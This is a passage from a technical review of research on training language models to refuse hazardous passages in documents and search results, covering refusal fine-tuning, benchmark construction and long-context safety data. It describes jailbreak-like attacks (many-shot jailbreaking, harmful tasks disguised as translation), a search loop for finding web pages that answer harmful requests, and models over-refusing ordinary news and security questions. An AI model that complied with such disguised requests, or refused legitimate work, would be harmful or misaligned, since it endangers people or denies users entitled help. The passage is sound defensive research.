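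For a single task with instruction $a$, let $x_i^-$ be a malicious document and $y_i^-$ its refusal. Let $x_i^+$ be an ordinary Alpaca prompt and $y_i^+$ its normal answer. With $M$ ordinary examples and $N$ refusals, the loss is

$$L_{\text{single}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log p_\theta(y_i^+ \mid x_i^+) \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i^- \mid a, x_i^-).$$

The mixed version spreads the refusals over $k$ tasks with instructions $a_1, \ldots, a_k$, with $B$ refusals for each:

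$$L_{\text{mixed}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log p_\theta(y_i^+ \mid x_i^+) \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log p_\theta(y_{ij}^- \mid a_j, x_{ij}^-).$$

The paper gives both objectives without the minus signs shown here. Without those signs, the expressions are log-likelihoods, and minimising them would make the refusals less likely.

Each training set combined 10, 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 refusals with $M$ = 20,000 other examples. At 500, refusals made up 2.4% of the set, close to the share that Bianchi and colleagues recommend. The mixed version used the same total numbers of refusals, split evenly across the five tasks.

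The second sum in each loss contains only malicious documents. The harmless examples all come from Alpaca, and the researchers added no harmless documents with the same five task instructions. As a result, nearly every time one of these instructions appeared above or below a long text, the correct response was to refuse. A model could reduce the loss by learning to recognise harmful content, or by learning to refuse whenever a long document comes with a task.

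### How far refusals carried over to other tasks

Fu and colleagues measured the share of documents on which a model carried out the task instead of refusing. For the 100 malicious documents, a lower share means a stronger defence. When models were trained and tested on the same task, 500 refusals gave the best results overall, and more refusals added little or made the results worse. Case conversion was the hardest task to defend. Llama 2 still converted 75% of the malicious documents after training on 500 case-conversion refusals, and 85% after training on 2,000. This may be because a model can restore capital letters almost word by word, making little use of the text's meaning.

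Each model was trained on one task and tested on the other four to see whether the training transferred. The table shows the average percentage of malicious documents that the model still processed on those four tasks, with a column for the task used in training.

| Model and number of refusals | Summarisation | Sentiment | Translation | Case conversion | Next sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
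| Llama 1, 100 | 86.8 | 90.8 | 87.0 | 82.0 | 88.8 |
| Llama 1, 500 | 57.5 | 41.8 | 36.3 | 49.3 | 34.5 |
| Llama 1, 1,000 | 46.5 | 69.0 | 32.3 | 46.3 | 33.0 |
| Llama 1, 2,000 | 22.0 | 56.8 | 34.0 | 41.3 | 33.5 |
| Llama 2, 100 | 55.3 | 73.3 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 2, 500 | 38.0 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 59.5 | 62.3 |
| Llama 2, 1,000 | 47.0 | 66.8 | 51.0 | 67.0 | 55.5 |
| Llama 2, 2,000 | 46.3 | 58.3 | 64.3 | 65.3 | 59.0 |

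After training on only 10 refusals, the models processed between 93.0% and 99.5% of the malicious documents. Training on more refusals reduced this, and much of the effect carried over to other tasks. But in its best result, after training on 500 summarisation refusals, Llama 2 still translated, converted, continued or classified a malicious document in 152 of 400 attempts (38.0%).

Fu and colleagues conclude that both models do best when they train on summarisation. They had reason to expect this, because *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reports that models summarise malicious documents effectively but often refuse to translate them, and it seems sensible to train on the task where the model is weakest. The table supports their conclusion for Llama 2 at 100 refusals and above, but mostly not for Llama 1. At 500 refusals, summarisation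 was the worst of the five training tasks for Llama 1, and next-sentence prediction was the best. At 1,000, summarisation was second worst. It came first only at 2,000, when the model was also refusing most harmless news articles.

Even for Llama 2, the comparison isn't quite fair, because each model is tested only on the four tasks it wasn't trained on. The model trained on summarisation is therefore not tested on summarisation, where the researchers' reasoning implies that models are most likely to comply, while the other four models are. Each task makes up a quarter of a model's average. If the models were otherwise equal, the processing rate would have to be about 65 points higher on summarisation than on the task that replaced it to produce summarisation's 16.3-point lead at 500 refusals. A difference that large seems unlikely, so most of this lead is probably real. The leads at 100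 and 1,000 refusals are only 4 points, which a 16-point difference on one task would explain. Chance could also explain them, since each figure is based on 400 answers about the same 100 documents and has a margin of error of several points.

Earlier models' weakness on summarisation made it the natural choice for training, but more recent models do not share that weakness. Chu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine harmless tasks applied to harmful texts of about 311 tokens. Translation into Chinese produced harmful responses most often, at 51.2% on average. A developer who wants to train on the weakest task therefore has to test their own model to find it.

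Spreading the refusals over all five tasks worked better than concentrating them on one. Llama 2 converted 30% of malicious documents after 500 mixed refusals, compared with 75% after 500 case-conversion refusals, even though only 100 of the mixed examples were about case conversion. (The caption of the paper's table labels these results as being for harmless documents, but the discussion treats a lower figure as a better defence, which makes sense only for malicious ones.) The 400 refusals from the other four tasks evidently helped more than 400 additional case-conversion refusals did. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the mixed training still fails to block many malicious documents.

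The measure counts every failure to refuse equally, although refusing matters much more on some tasks than on others. A model that changes the capitalization of a weapons manual returns the whole manual, while one that labels the manual's tone as negative returns a single word. A three-sentence summary falls somewhere in between, and Llama 2's summary of the break-in plan would have been little help to a burglar.

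The user in these tests also already has the document, so refusing to summarise it denies them little that they couldn't get by reading it. When the model uses a search tool, the user may see a hazardous passage only if the model passes it on, so a failure can do more harm. But a refusal may also be worse for the user, who asked about something else and didn't choose the page. Fu and colleagues' documents were malicious throughout, so their models never had to separate a dangerous passage from useful text around it.

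### The cost to harmless documents

To see what the training did to ordinary work, Fu and colleagues gave the models 100 harmless texts from the safety dataset that had supplied some of the malicious ones, and 100 news articles unrelated to any of the training documents. These are the percentages of the news articles that each model agreed to summarise:

| Refusals in training | Llama 1, summarisation only | Llama 1, mixed tasks | Llama 2, summarisation only | Llama 2, mixed tasks |
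|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 99 | 97 | 97 |
| 100 | 99 | 98 | 97 | 97 |
| 500 | 82 | 29 | 97 | 96 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 9 | 98 | 97 |
| 2,000 | 28 | 9 | 98 | 97 |

Llama 1 learned to refuse to summarise news articles. After training on 500 mixed refusals it summarised 29% of them, and after 1,000 only 9%, while Llama 2 summarised at least 96% throughout. In their discussion, Fu and colleagues say that Llama 1 refused about 80% of news articles after 500 refusals, but the table above gives only 18% for the version trained on summarisation. The larger figure may include other tasks, but they do not explain the difference.

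After training on 2,000 summarisation refusals, Llama 1 processed only 22.0% of malicious documents on the four other tasks, the lowest figure in the transfer table. But it also summarised only 28% of harmless news articles. The tasks differ, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the model was refusing documents in general rather than distinguishing harmful ones from harmless ones.

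After training on 500 mixed refusals, Llama 1 still summarised 83% of the harmless texts from the safety dataset, so it wasn't refusing every text that came with a task. It may have used length as a cue, since news articles are long, like the malicious documents, while most Alpaca prompts are short. If so, the training data needed long harmless documents with the same instructions and normal answers. Fu and colleagues did not test this, but it fits Bianchi and colleagues' suspicion that models over-refuse because their training data lacks harmless examples that resemble harmful ones.

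Llama 2 received the same data and avoided the problem, so the data cannot be the whole explanation. Llama 2 may have been the better model. It also had the advantage of having written the refusals itself. It was in effect trained to answer without a system message as it already would with one, so it had to distinguish harmful documents from harmless ones but not learn a new way of responding. Llama 1 had to imitate another model's judgement from a few hundred examples, and a crude rule may have been the easiest thing to learn. The paper doesn't test this explanation either. In practice, a dataset that works well on the model that generated its responses may affect another model quite differently.

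Llama 2 still lost some helpfulness on the harmless texts from the safety dataset, which are closer in subject to the malicious ones. It summarised 93% of them after training on 500 summarisation refusals and 87% after training on 500 mixed refusals. The loss is modest, but it affects documents where users with legitimate reasons, such as researchers and content moderators, most need the model to distinguish harmless text from malicious text.

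### Safety data that covers several tasks

Companies often fine-tune a model for a particular job, and this can weaken its safety even when all the data are harmless. In *Multitask Mayhem*, Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless examples of summarisation, code, translation or classification. They then gave each model 205 harmful prompts, divided among text generation, code, translation and classification, and had GPT-4o judge whether the model answered or refused.

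Before any fine-tuning, all three models refused every harmful text-generation prompt. But GPT-4o-mini translated 91.8% of the harmful French texts, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 80.4% of the harmful classification prompts. Fine-tuning on code weakened refusals the most. Afterward, Llama answered 90.2% of the code prompts and 100% of the translation prompts.

The researchers tried two remedies, each a set of examples 20% as large as the harmless data. The first was a sample of 200 examples from Bianchi and colleagues, which cover only text generation. The second was a sample from the researchers' own MultiTaskBench, a set of 2,020 harmful prompts across all four tasks and eight categories of prohibited use, such as weapons, drugs and malicious code. The table shows the percentage of harmful translation prompts that two of the models answered.

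| Fine-tuned on | GPT-4o-mini, no safety data | With text-only safety data | With MultiTaskBench | Llama-3.1-8B, no safety data | With text-only safety data | With MultiTaskBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 93.9 | 61.2 | 4.1 | 43.1 | 2 | 0 |
| Code | 95.9 | 44.9 | 6.1 | 100 | 74 | 0 |
| Translation | 91.8 | 57.1 | 6.1 | 98 | 98 | 35 |
| Classification | 89.8 | 46.9 | 8.2 | 68.6 | 36 | 0 |

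The text-only examples helped with translation in most cases, but left GPT-4o-mini answering around half of the harmful prompts. They removed nearly all of the problem in Llama when it was fine-tuned on summarisation, but had no effect when it was fine-tuned on translation. In the translation case, the other 1,000 examples had all taught the model to translate whatever it received, and 200 refusals of a different kind of request didn't counter that. MultiTaskBench was also least effective when Llama was fine-tuned on translation, leaving it translating 35% of the harmful texts.

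These results confirm Fu and colleagues' finding that refusals learned on one kind of task only partly protect others, and that mixing tasks works better. They also cast doubt on the idea that a developer can concentrate on a single vulnerable task, but they do not refute it, because the text-only examples put the harm in the request and no model in this experiment was trained on summarisation refusals. Eiras et al. (2025), in *Do as I Do (Safely)*, also found that safety data worked better than existing methods when it imitated the format and prompting style of the task data.

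MultiTaskBench's training prompts cover the same four tasks as its test, so its low figures are evidence that a model can learn to refuse on tasks it was trained on, but not that refusal transfers to other tasks. Fu and colleagues tested transfer by leaving four tasks out of training, and their results were much weaker.

Most of the prompts in MultiTaskBench are also short requests rather than documents. The translation items come closest to documents. The researchers had an uncensored model answer harmful prompts and then ran the answers through a translation program, so each item pairs a harmless request with harmful text. But one of their example failures is an abusive French tweet that the model translated into English. A moderator might need that translation, and it gives nobody a dangerous capability. The rates of answered prompts therefore overstate how much serious harm the training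 prevented.

After this training, most models answered only slightly fewer harmless prompts. With MultiTaskBench added, GPT-4o-mini and Llama answered at most 4 percentage points fewer on the task they had been learning, while Gemini lost about 12 points on both summarisation and translation. Jan and colleagues' models had been trained on 1,000 harmless examples of the task they were tested on, unlike Fu and colleagues' models. This may partly explain why none of Jan and colleagues' models collapsed as Llama 1 did.

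With less safety data, the model still failed to answer some harmless prompts. When Jan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on all four tasks together with 5% MultiTaskBench data, it answered only 78% of the harmless translation prompts from its usual source. On harmless prompts from other sources, it answered 93% for translation and 82% for classification. It also still answered 25.5% of the harmful classification prompts and 8% of the harmful translation prompts. There is no figure for the same model without the safety data, so some of these failures may have another cause.

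## How are the hazardous pages and tool outputs made?

Fu and colleagues took their malicious documents from existing collections. This takes the least work, but the text rarely looks like what a search engine returns. A developer who wants something like the forum post in the depot example can also search for real pages, have a model write pages, or train a model to imitate the tool. Most of the procedures published in detail were designed for test sets, and a developer would have to change each of them to produce training data.

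### Reusing labelled text

When the material comes from an existing collection, most of the work is cleaning it. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) built its set of harmful requests in a typical way. It started from published attack prompts, generated more to fill gaps, dropped near-duplicates by comparing strings, and balanced the categories. It also checked by hand that no prompt repeated or trivially paraphrased an item in its three test benchmarks. The same steps would work for documents, but the text would also have to be placed where a tool output would be.

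A classifier can also label ordinary web text in bulk. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) scored about 500 million web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). Documents scoring 3 or more made up 27.6 billion tokens, or 5.5% of the total. The researchers kept these in the training data and added a short comment to each, discussing the document in light of written principles. They also added comments to an equal amount of harmless text so that the model wouldn't see comments only beside harmful material.

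This is real text at almost no cost per page, but the labels are a poor fit. A general harm score doesn't separate a hateful rant from working instructions, and only the instructions count as a hazardous passage here. The score also covers only the document, so somebody still has to find a request for which a search would plausibly return it.

### Searching for real pages

Nawal and colleagues began with the requests. Their collection, HarmURLBench, covers 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. For each request they ran a loop:

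1. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters writes a search query of 5 to 12 words, aimed at pages that are on topic and at least partly useful for the request.
2. A search aggregator passes the query to Google, DuckDuckGo and Yandex and returns up to 15 addresses.
3. The software fetches each page, and GPT-4 scores it from 1 to 5 for relevance and for stance.
4. Pages with a relevance of 3 or more enter a pool, sorted by stance.
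5. The Qwen model diagnoses why the query fell short (defensive wording, for instance, attracts security blogs) and writes another, for up to ten rounds.

The loop is expensive because GPT-4 may have to read up to 150 pages per request (ten rounds of 15 results), or 48,000 in all. The goal was one page at each stance level for every request, or 1,600 pages, and the final set has 1,405. The researchers never searched for pages that oppose the harmful act, but some turned up anyway because web searches return a mixture of stances.

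The second score, "stance", has a slightly misleading name, since it measures how fully the page provides what the request asks for. GPT-4 had to judge the page as if a model had written it in reply to the request. A page scores 5 if it provides everything requested, 3 if it gives partial instructions, 2 if it discusses the subject without providing anything, and 1 if it steers the reader away. An article that condemns an attack but gives the whole method should therefore score high, which is what a builder looking for hazardous passages needs.

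The search found a page with a score of 5 for 296 of the 320 requests. Not all of these pages are dangerous, because some HarmBench requests ask for copyrighted text, and a page that prints the full text satisfies them completely.

To check the scores, two graduate students rated 300 of the pages, 60 from each stance level, without seeing GPT-4's ratings. The measure of agreement was quadratic-weighted kappa,

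$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}},$$

where $O_{ij}$ is the share of pages that one rater scored $i$ and the other scored $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if their ratings were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Between GPT-4 and the main human rater, kappa was 0.81 for relevance and 0.72 for stance. Between the two students it was 0.83 and 0.77, so GPT-4 agreed with a person almost as well as another person did.

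Because the formula squares each difference, it counts a four-point disagreement sixteen times as heavily as a one-point one. Most of the disagreements were by one point, such as 2 against 3 for stance, mainly on pages that warn against something but still contain working detail. Such errors have little effect on a test that averages over hundreds of pages. But in training data, the line between 2 and 3 is roughly where a page starts to count as hazardous, and a model probably learns most from the pages near that line. Nawal and colleagues removed the clearly ambiguous pages, but a builder of training data might do better to keep them and pay for more raters.

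### Starting from the page

Indira Saravanan and Fraser worked in the opposite direction. They drew up 20 categories of harm, found Wikipedia articles likely to contain harmful information in each, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 decide whether each article contained anything actionable, such as specific techniques, quantities or materials. They instructed the model to reject purely historical or descriptive articles and any doubtful ones. For each article that qualified, it wrote questions that an ill-intentioned user who had not seen the article might ask, quoted the passages that helped to answer them, and summarised the answer that an unsafe response would give.

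This needs no search loop, and it shows the builder which part of the article is hazardous, whereas HarmURLBench scores only whole pages. Once someone has marked the hazardous part, it is much easier to write and check a target response that uses most of the page but leaves that part out.

The procedure yielded 987 questions, but their topics depend on what Wikipedia covers. There are 304 questions about explosives and 135 about cyber-attacks, compared with 8 about biological weapons and 7 about radiological ones. The researchers therefore ran their experiments on a balanced version with at most 20 questions per category, 346 in total.

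Some questions also seem to have been written from the article. For example, few people would ask what method a named work describes for causing fatal car accidents unless they had read about that work. GPT-4.1-mini classified 200 questions in the balanced set as directly answered by their articles and the other 146 as only partly answered. The researchers cut each article at about 12,000 characters, which may have removed some of the answers.

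Wikipedia is also unusually tidy. If all the hazardous passages in the training data were encyclopaedia prose, the training would not cover hazardous material in forums, shop pages or badly formatted manuals.

### Turning the test sets into training data

Every request in both collections is harmful, so neither covers the historian's case. A fairly simple fix for the Wikipedia procedure would be to prompt for an innocent question whose search results would plausibly include the article.

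Searching the web with innocent questions would be inefficient, because few of the results would be hazardous. *SafeSearch* (the benchmark by Dong, Guo and colleagues) collected 8,933 results for 1,000 everyday queries, and GPT-4.1 judged 4.3% of them to be probable content farms, meaning sites that publish shallow articles to attract search traffic. Those pages are merely low-quality, and dangerous ones are presumably rarer. It would be more efficient to search with harmful queries, as Nawal and colleagues did, and write an innocent question for each hazardous page afterwards. The builder would then have to check that the question could really lead to that page.

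Neither collection has target responses to train on. RAG-Safety-Bench supplies a reference answer for each question, but a safe model should not give that answer. Training on the collections would also spoil them as tests, so a developer would have to rerun the procedures with different requests and articles.

### Having a model write the page

A model can write a hazardous page for an innocent request, in any style. Dong and colleagues did this for 300 test cases. A reasoning model, o4-mini, first invents a realistic situation and the user's question. It then chooses a bad outcome and a kind of website that could cause it. It also writes a checklist for judging the agent's answer and guidelines for the page, including the required format and key facts. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, writes the page from the guidelines and a given date. The software adds this page after five real Google results,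 each cut to 2,000 tokens.

Many drafts fail, so there are two filters, both of which use an agent based on the small model Qwen3-8B. The bad outcome has to occur when the generated page is among the results, and it must not occur when the page is absent. The share of drafts that passed varied widely:

| Type of risk | Drafts | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 192 | 31.3% |
| Misinformation | 318 | 18.9% |
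| Bias | 330 | 18.2% |
| Harmful output | 867 | 6.9% |
| Prompt injection | 883 | 6.8% |

Harmful output is the type closest to hazardous passages, although its sample questions are about things like homemade pesticide, where the user is the person likely to be harmed. It took about 14 drafts to get one usable case. The filters can't show whether the other drafts failed because the page was badly written or because Qwen3-8B handled it well.

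Someone building training data could relax the requirement that the agent fail, since examples the model already handles well are still correct and may help preserve that behaviour. However, running the filter on the model to be trained would pick out that model's own failures.

The filter also rewards pages for misleading an agent, which is different from being realistic. When Dong and colleagues showed the page-writing model a real website as an example, its pages became slightly less effective, which they attributed to the example distracting the model. A page that looks more like a real website might still be useful for training, even if it misleads fewer agents.

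The choice of model for writing the page made little difference. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4.1-mini raised the rate of unsafe answers by 4.4 percentage points for one agent and 1.4 for another. Planning the cases was harder, and using Qwen3-8B instead of o4-mini lowered the rate by 12 to 20 points for four agents.

Chu and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether generated text can stand in for real text. They generated the harmful texts for their tests with a model that had no safety training. To check the effect of using generated text, they had uncensored models rewrite 200 harmful posts from the message board 4chan with the same meaning. A moderation tool still classified 184 of the rewrites as harmful, and tests on these rewrites and their originals showed no significant difference between the two.

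This is encouraging, but the comparison is narrow. Each rewrite started from a real post, so the experiment tested the effect of wording, not of invented content. Message-board posts are also very different from technical instructions. And Chu and colleagues measured how models respond to such text, which doesn't show that training on it would work equally well.

Using several models to write the pages would vary the style, but it is uncertain whether that would make a trained model safer. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compares general fine-tuning data from one model with data from several, and measures harmful answers under attack. Small models were especially at risk after training on the output of a single small model, but more varied data increased the risk for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. None of this data consisted of hazardous pages, so the result is only a reason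 to test the mixture on the model being trained.

### Simulating the tool

A search agent may make a very large number of tool calls during training, and a written page covers only one of them. In *GTM*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to simulate the tool. The model receives a description of the tool and the agent's call, and writes what the tool might have returned.

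To create training data for the simulator, a language model invented fields and subfields, such as finance and stock trading, and then wrote specifications for tools in each. Adding specifications from two existing collections and removing tools with very similar names left more than 20,000 tools. A model then wrote calls and outputs for each tool. Filters removed examples with formatting errors, contradictory parameters, or outputs that didn't suit the call. The training set also included faulty calls, such as one with a missing parameter, paired with suitable error messages.

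Ren and colleagues had a larger model evaluate the simulator, which passed every check on 95.5% of single calls, 86.7% of calls within longer conversations and 86.1% of faulty calls. The simulator was also nearly as good as a commercial search service for training an agent. When tested with real search, an agent trained with simulated search reached a peak score of 0.418, compared with 0.424 for an agent trained on the real service. Each training step took 105 seconds with the simulator and 661 seconds with the service. The simulator answered a single query only about twice as fast, so much of the time saved probably came from avoiding the service's limit of 40 requests per minute.

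However, the simulator received the correct answer to each question during training and wrote search results based on it, so it only had to put supplied content into a plausible format. For safety data, a developer would likewise have to supply the hazardous passage, and the simulator would turn it into a set of results. Without that passage, such a small model might well invent instructions that are wrong or too vague to count as hazardous.

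The simulator also performed poorly on a kind of tool missing from its training data. The researchers removed everything resembling a document-retrieval tool from that data, then used the simulator to train a retrieval agent. The agent's accuracy reached 0.34 after 40 steps and then collapsed as errors accumulated, while training with the real tool brought it to about 0.40. Thirty steps with the simulator followed by seventy with the real tool worked as well as using the real tool throughout, but saved only about 15% of the time during the simulated phase.

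A comparison of the simulator's training tools with more than 39,000 tools in a public marketplace found an overlap of a little over 20%. Most of the missing tools were tied to a particular platform, such as Slack or GitHub, or were used to manage servers. Their outputs depend on the state of a real system, which a language model can only guess. For a specialised tool that checks code for graphics processors, the simulator needed further training on real outputs. It then predicted with about 91% accuracy whether the code would compile.

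These experiments involved no dangerous content. The simulator could cheaply supply the harmless calls in a training session, but it is untested whether its search results would convincingly include a hazardous passage.

### What a model could learn in place of the hazard

Some checks apply to all four methods. The hazardous passage has to be in the text the model receives, after any shortening, and the supposedly harmless pages have to lack it. Indira Saravanan and Fraser confirmed the latter for all 346 sets of related articles by having a model look for the answer in them.

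Duplicate pages are harder to catch than duplicate requests, because many websites copy each other's text under different titles. Comparing names, as Ren and colleagues did for tools, would miss those copies, so a builder has to compare the body text.

Training data can also overlap with a test set when differently worded questions in each lead to the same Wikipedia article. Checking only the questions for paraphrases would miss this, but comparing web addresses and article identifiers would catch most cases.

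The most troublesome defect is a superficial cue that reveals the hazard, as document length may have done for Llama 1. Even a missing date could be such a cue if it occurred only in the hazardous examples.

RAG-Safety-Bench contains such a cue, which is harmless in a test but would matter if somebody trained on the data as it stands. The number of articles supplied with each question depends on their type:

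| Type of article | 1 article | 2 articles | 3 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer | 346 | 0 | 0 |
| Same topic, no answer | 0 | 2 | 344 |
| Random | 1 | 24 | 321 |

A model could learn to refuse whenever it sees only one article, and that rule would correctly predict whether an example is hazardous in 1,037 of the 1,038 examples with documents. The cleaned articles can also differ greatly in length. In one published record, a random article has 32 characters left, while the article with the answer has 9,217.

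Generated pages can cause a similar problem. In Dong and colleagues' design, a model always writes the page that causes trouble, and the surrounding pages are real. A model trained on that arrangement could learn to distrust machine-written prose. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as a filter, caught 44.2% of the generated pages, which is some evidence that they are recognisable. A manual review found that it succeeded mostly because little had been done to disguise the pages' nature. But the filter may have picked up on crude advertising or wild claims, which are legitimate reasons for distrust, and it missed more than half of the pages.

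To break the link between origin and hazard, the same model should write harmless pages in the same format, some of the hazardous pages should be real, and all pages should pass through the same text-extraction software. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* follows this principle with its comments on harmless documents. A builder could test for remaining cues by deleting the hazardous passages, deleting passages of similar length from the harmless pages, and training a simple classifier on what remains. If the classifier can still identify the hazardous pages, the remaining text contains a cue, although that cue may just be the topic. None of the projects described here reports such a test.

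### Refusals, redaction and release

A well-behaved model may refuse to write a hazardous page. Dong and colleagues tried Qwen3-8B because they worry that hosted models will increasingly refuse to generate test cases. Uncensored models rarely refuse, but 16 of Chu and colleagues' 200 rewrites no longer counted as harmful. A model may also comply only partly, leaving out the important step or adding warnings. If the builder doesn't notice, the training set will contain "hazardous" pages that aren't hazardous, and the warnings will become another cue.

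Indira Saravanan and Fraser largely avoided this difficulty, because Claude only had to write questions about existing articles and summarise the answers. They still did not test any commercial models, because asking one their questions would have broken the provider's terms and risked a ban. A company that builds training data with another company's model could face the same obstacle.

One way to make the data safer to store is to redact the page, replacing quantities or steps with a placeholder. But this may also remove what the example is meant to teach. Once the dangerous detail is gone, an answer that copies the whole page is harmless, so the model gets no practice in leaving anything out. In preference training, the worse response would repeat a placeholder, and the model might learn only to avoid placeholders.

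Nobody appears to have compared training on redacted pages with training on intact ones. The nearest evidence is Nawal and colleagues' finding that models refused again when they masked the words specific to a page's topic. Since models already refuse when a page is redacted that heavily, training on it would correct little. But even warning pages made models less safe, so training on pages that keep their subject but lose their quantities could still teach a model not to supply those quantities from memory. It is much less likely to teach the model to withhold a detail that is on the page.

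Developers could also replace the real detail with something equally specific that doesn't work. The model would then still have something to leave out, and a leak of the data would do less harm. But an expert would have to confirm that the altered version is useless, and a capable model might learn to respond to the error. This approach also seems untested.

The projects also differ over how much to publish. Indira Saravanan and Fraser released their benchmark openly, arguing that Wikipedia is already public and that their collection doesn't make the information meaningfully easier to find. Nawal and colleagues released only the documentation and scoring rubric openly. Researchers who want the addresses, labels and stored pages must identify themselves and agree to use them only for research and not to share them. The caution makes sense, because a list of web pages ranked by how fully they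 answer harmful requests would save an attacker a lot of searching. The restrictions protect the list better than the method, since the paper describes the search loop in detail.

Using real pages, unlike generated ones, creates an obligation to the publishers, who still own the text. Nawal and colleagues let page owners ask for its removal. A page is easy to delete from a test set, but a developer who has already trained on it would have to retrain the model to remove its influence, even after deleting the copy.

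## How are hazardous and harmless passages combined?

In the depot example, the last of the five search results is hazardous, and it concerns the same material as the question. For every example, a dataset builder has to decide how much of the retrieved text is hazardous, where the hazardous text appears, and whether it is relevant to the request. If one of these never varies, the model can learn that pattern instead of learning to recognize hazardous text. For instance, if the hazardous result always comes fifth, the model can do well in training by ignoring the fifth result.

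The fullest published attempt to mix harmful and harmless text for training uses long documents instead of search results. In *LongSafety*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built about 17,000 training examples averaging 40,900 tokens, each with a safe target response. They also built a 1,000-question test, LongSafetyBench. The training set has ten tasks according to the paper's abstract but eight according to its body, and the test has ten.

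### Three kinds of long context

Huang and colleagues sort their examples by where the harm lies. Five of the eight training tasks are labeled "query harmful", meaning that a harmful question is paired with a harmless context. In one, Llama 3.1 picks keywords out of a question, and the matching Wikipedia introductions are placed before it. In another, GPT-4 proposes a political controversy, and a user from an affected group asks for reasons to hate one side of it. A third puts 10 to 30 harmless conversations before one that raises a safety problem. The fourth pairs real legal questions with the web pages they link to, and the fifth pairs medical exam questions with a textbook chapter. The questions in these last two tasks are ordinary, so the label hardly fits them, but they give the model some long contexts that call for a normal answer.

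In the "partially harmful" scenario, the researchers inserted harmful text into a harmless document. For the first of two training tasks, they wrote several harmful statements and safe responses by hand. They placed a statement in a text of 4,000 to 100,000 tokens, at depths that rose in steps of 5%, and asked the model about it. For the second, they inserted both harmful and morally good statements, and the model had to pick out only the harmful ones. The second design is more careful because a model can't succeed just by noticing that a sentence doesn't belong.

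The only training task in the "fully harmful" scenario joins 10 to 200 conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, then adds a last exchange with a good response. This copies many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that relies on the model continuing the pattern it has just read. For the test, the researchers also used crime novels and asked how a character committed a crime or how a victim might kill the criminal first.

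Only two of the tasks, a quarter of the total, put harmful text among harmless text, and in both the question is about the harmful statement itself. The historian, by contrast, never asks about the forum post. The HarmfulAdvice task in LongSafetyBench is closer to the historian's case. Its user has a legitimate goal, and the document describes several ways to reach it, one of them improper. Huang and colleagues used this task only for testing.

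The training also used only part of the data counted in the headline figures. It ran for 1,000 steps of eight examples each, or 8,000 examples, and most of the improvement came in the first 400 steps. The maximum length was 32,000 tokens, well below the average example's length, so much of the text must have been cut or dropped.

The main test had the same limit, and the researchers shortened documents that exceeded it by removing the middle. A 100,000-token document would keep only its first and last 16,000 tokens, so a statement inserted between 16% and 84% of the way through would be lost, but the question about it would remain.

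### What LongSafety achieved

Every question in LongSafetyBench is multiple-choice. Typically, one option misunderstands the task, one fails to find the information, one shows awareness of the danger but answers unsafely, and one is safe. The model's choice is the letter it gives the highest probability. The main score is the percentage of safe choices, and guessing would give about 25%. The table shows this score before and after training.

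| Model | All tasks | Partly harmful context | Trained tasks | Untrained tasks | All tasks, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2 → 50.6 | 42.8 → 47.4 | 40.6 → 41.1 | 44.9 → 56.9 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 48.8 → 52.2 | 52.5 → 43.5 | 53.9 → 49.6 | 45.3 → 53.9 | 43.7 → 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.4 → 66.5 | 60.7 → 66.3 | 59.0 → 62.2 | 46.4 → 69.4 | 49.6 → 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.7 → 42.8 | 50.4 → 58.2 | 49.2 → 53.4 | 28.4 → 35.7 | 37.3 → 45.5 |
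| InternLM2.5-7B | 40.9 → 47.2 | 48.8 → 50.3 | 39.0 → 41.0 | 42.2 → 51.3 | 40.4 → 46.0 |
| InternLM3-8B | 48.4 → 56.3 | 57.0 → 59.0 | 57.8 → 60.3 | 42.2 → 53.7 | 49.2 → 56.7 |

All six models improved overall, by between 3.4 and 15.1 points, and their average scores on general tests of ability rose slightly as well. The gains also held at 128,000 tokens, four times the longest training input, although for Llama-3.1-8B little was left of them. On partly harmful contexts the results are weaker. Five models gained between 1.5 and 7.9 points there, and Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.0. (The paper's text says that all the models improved in every scenario, which its own table contradicts.)

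Oddly, the models improved by an average of about 12 points on tasks they hadn't trained on, but by just over 1 point on tasks they had. Huang and colleagues take the larger gain as evidence of generalisation, but real generalisation would normally produce at least as large a gain on the trained tasks.

The kind of answer each task rewards may be part of the explanation. In the crime-novel tasks, none of which were in training, the safe option is a refusal or can be one. The trained tasks include answering medical exam questions and picking out harmful statements, which require the model to get the facts right. A model that had only become more likely to refuse would improve a lot on the crime-novel tasks but little on these.

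The paper describes five trained and five untrained tasks in the test, but the overall scores match an average that gives untrained tasks 60% of the weight, as if one trained task had been counted as untrained. Such an error can't explain much of the effect, since that task would have to gain about 70 points to produce all of it.

One published example supports the suspicion about refusals. A user who claims to be a cybersecurity analyst asks about common hacking techniques, the usual tools and how attackers gain access. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B chose an answer that named well-known techniques such as SQL injection and two widely used tools. After training, it chose a flat refusal with an offer to discuss legal testing. The benchmark counts the refusal as the safe answer, though an introductory security course would cover nearly everything in the first answer.

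A multiple-choice test also can't show what a model would write, because a model may pick the best of four answers and still copy much of a hazardous page when it writes its own.

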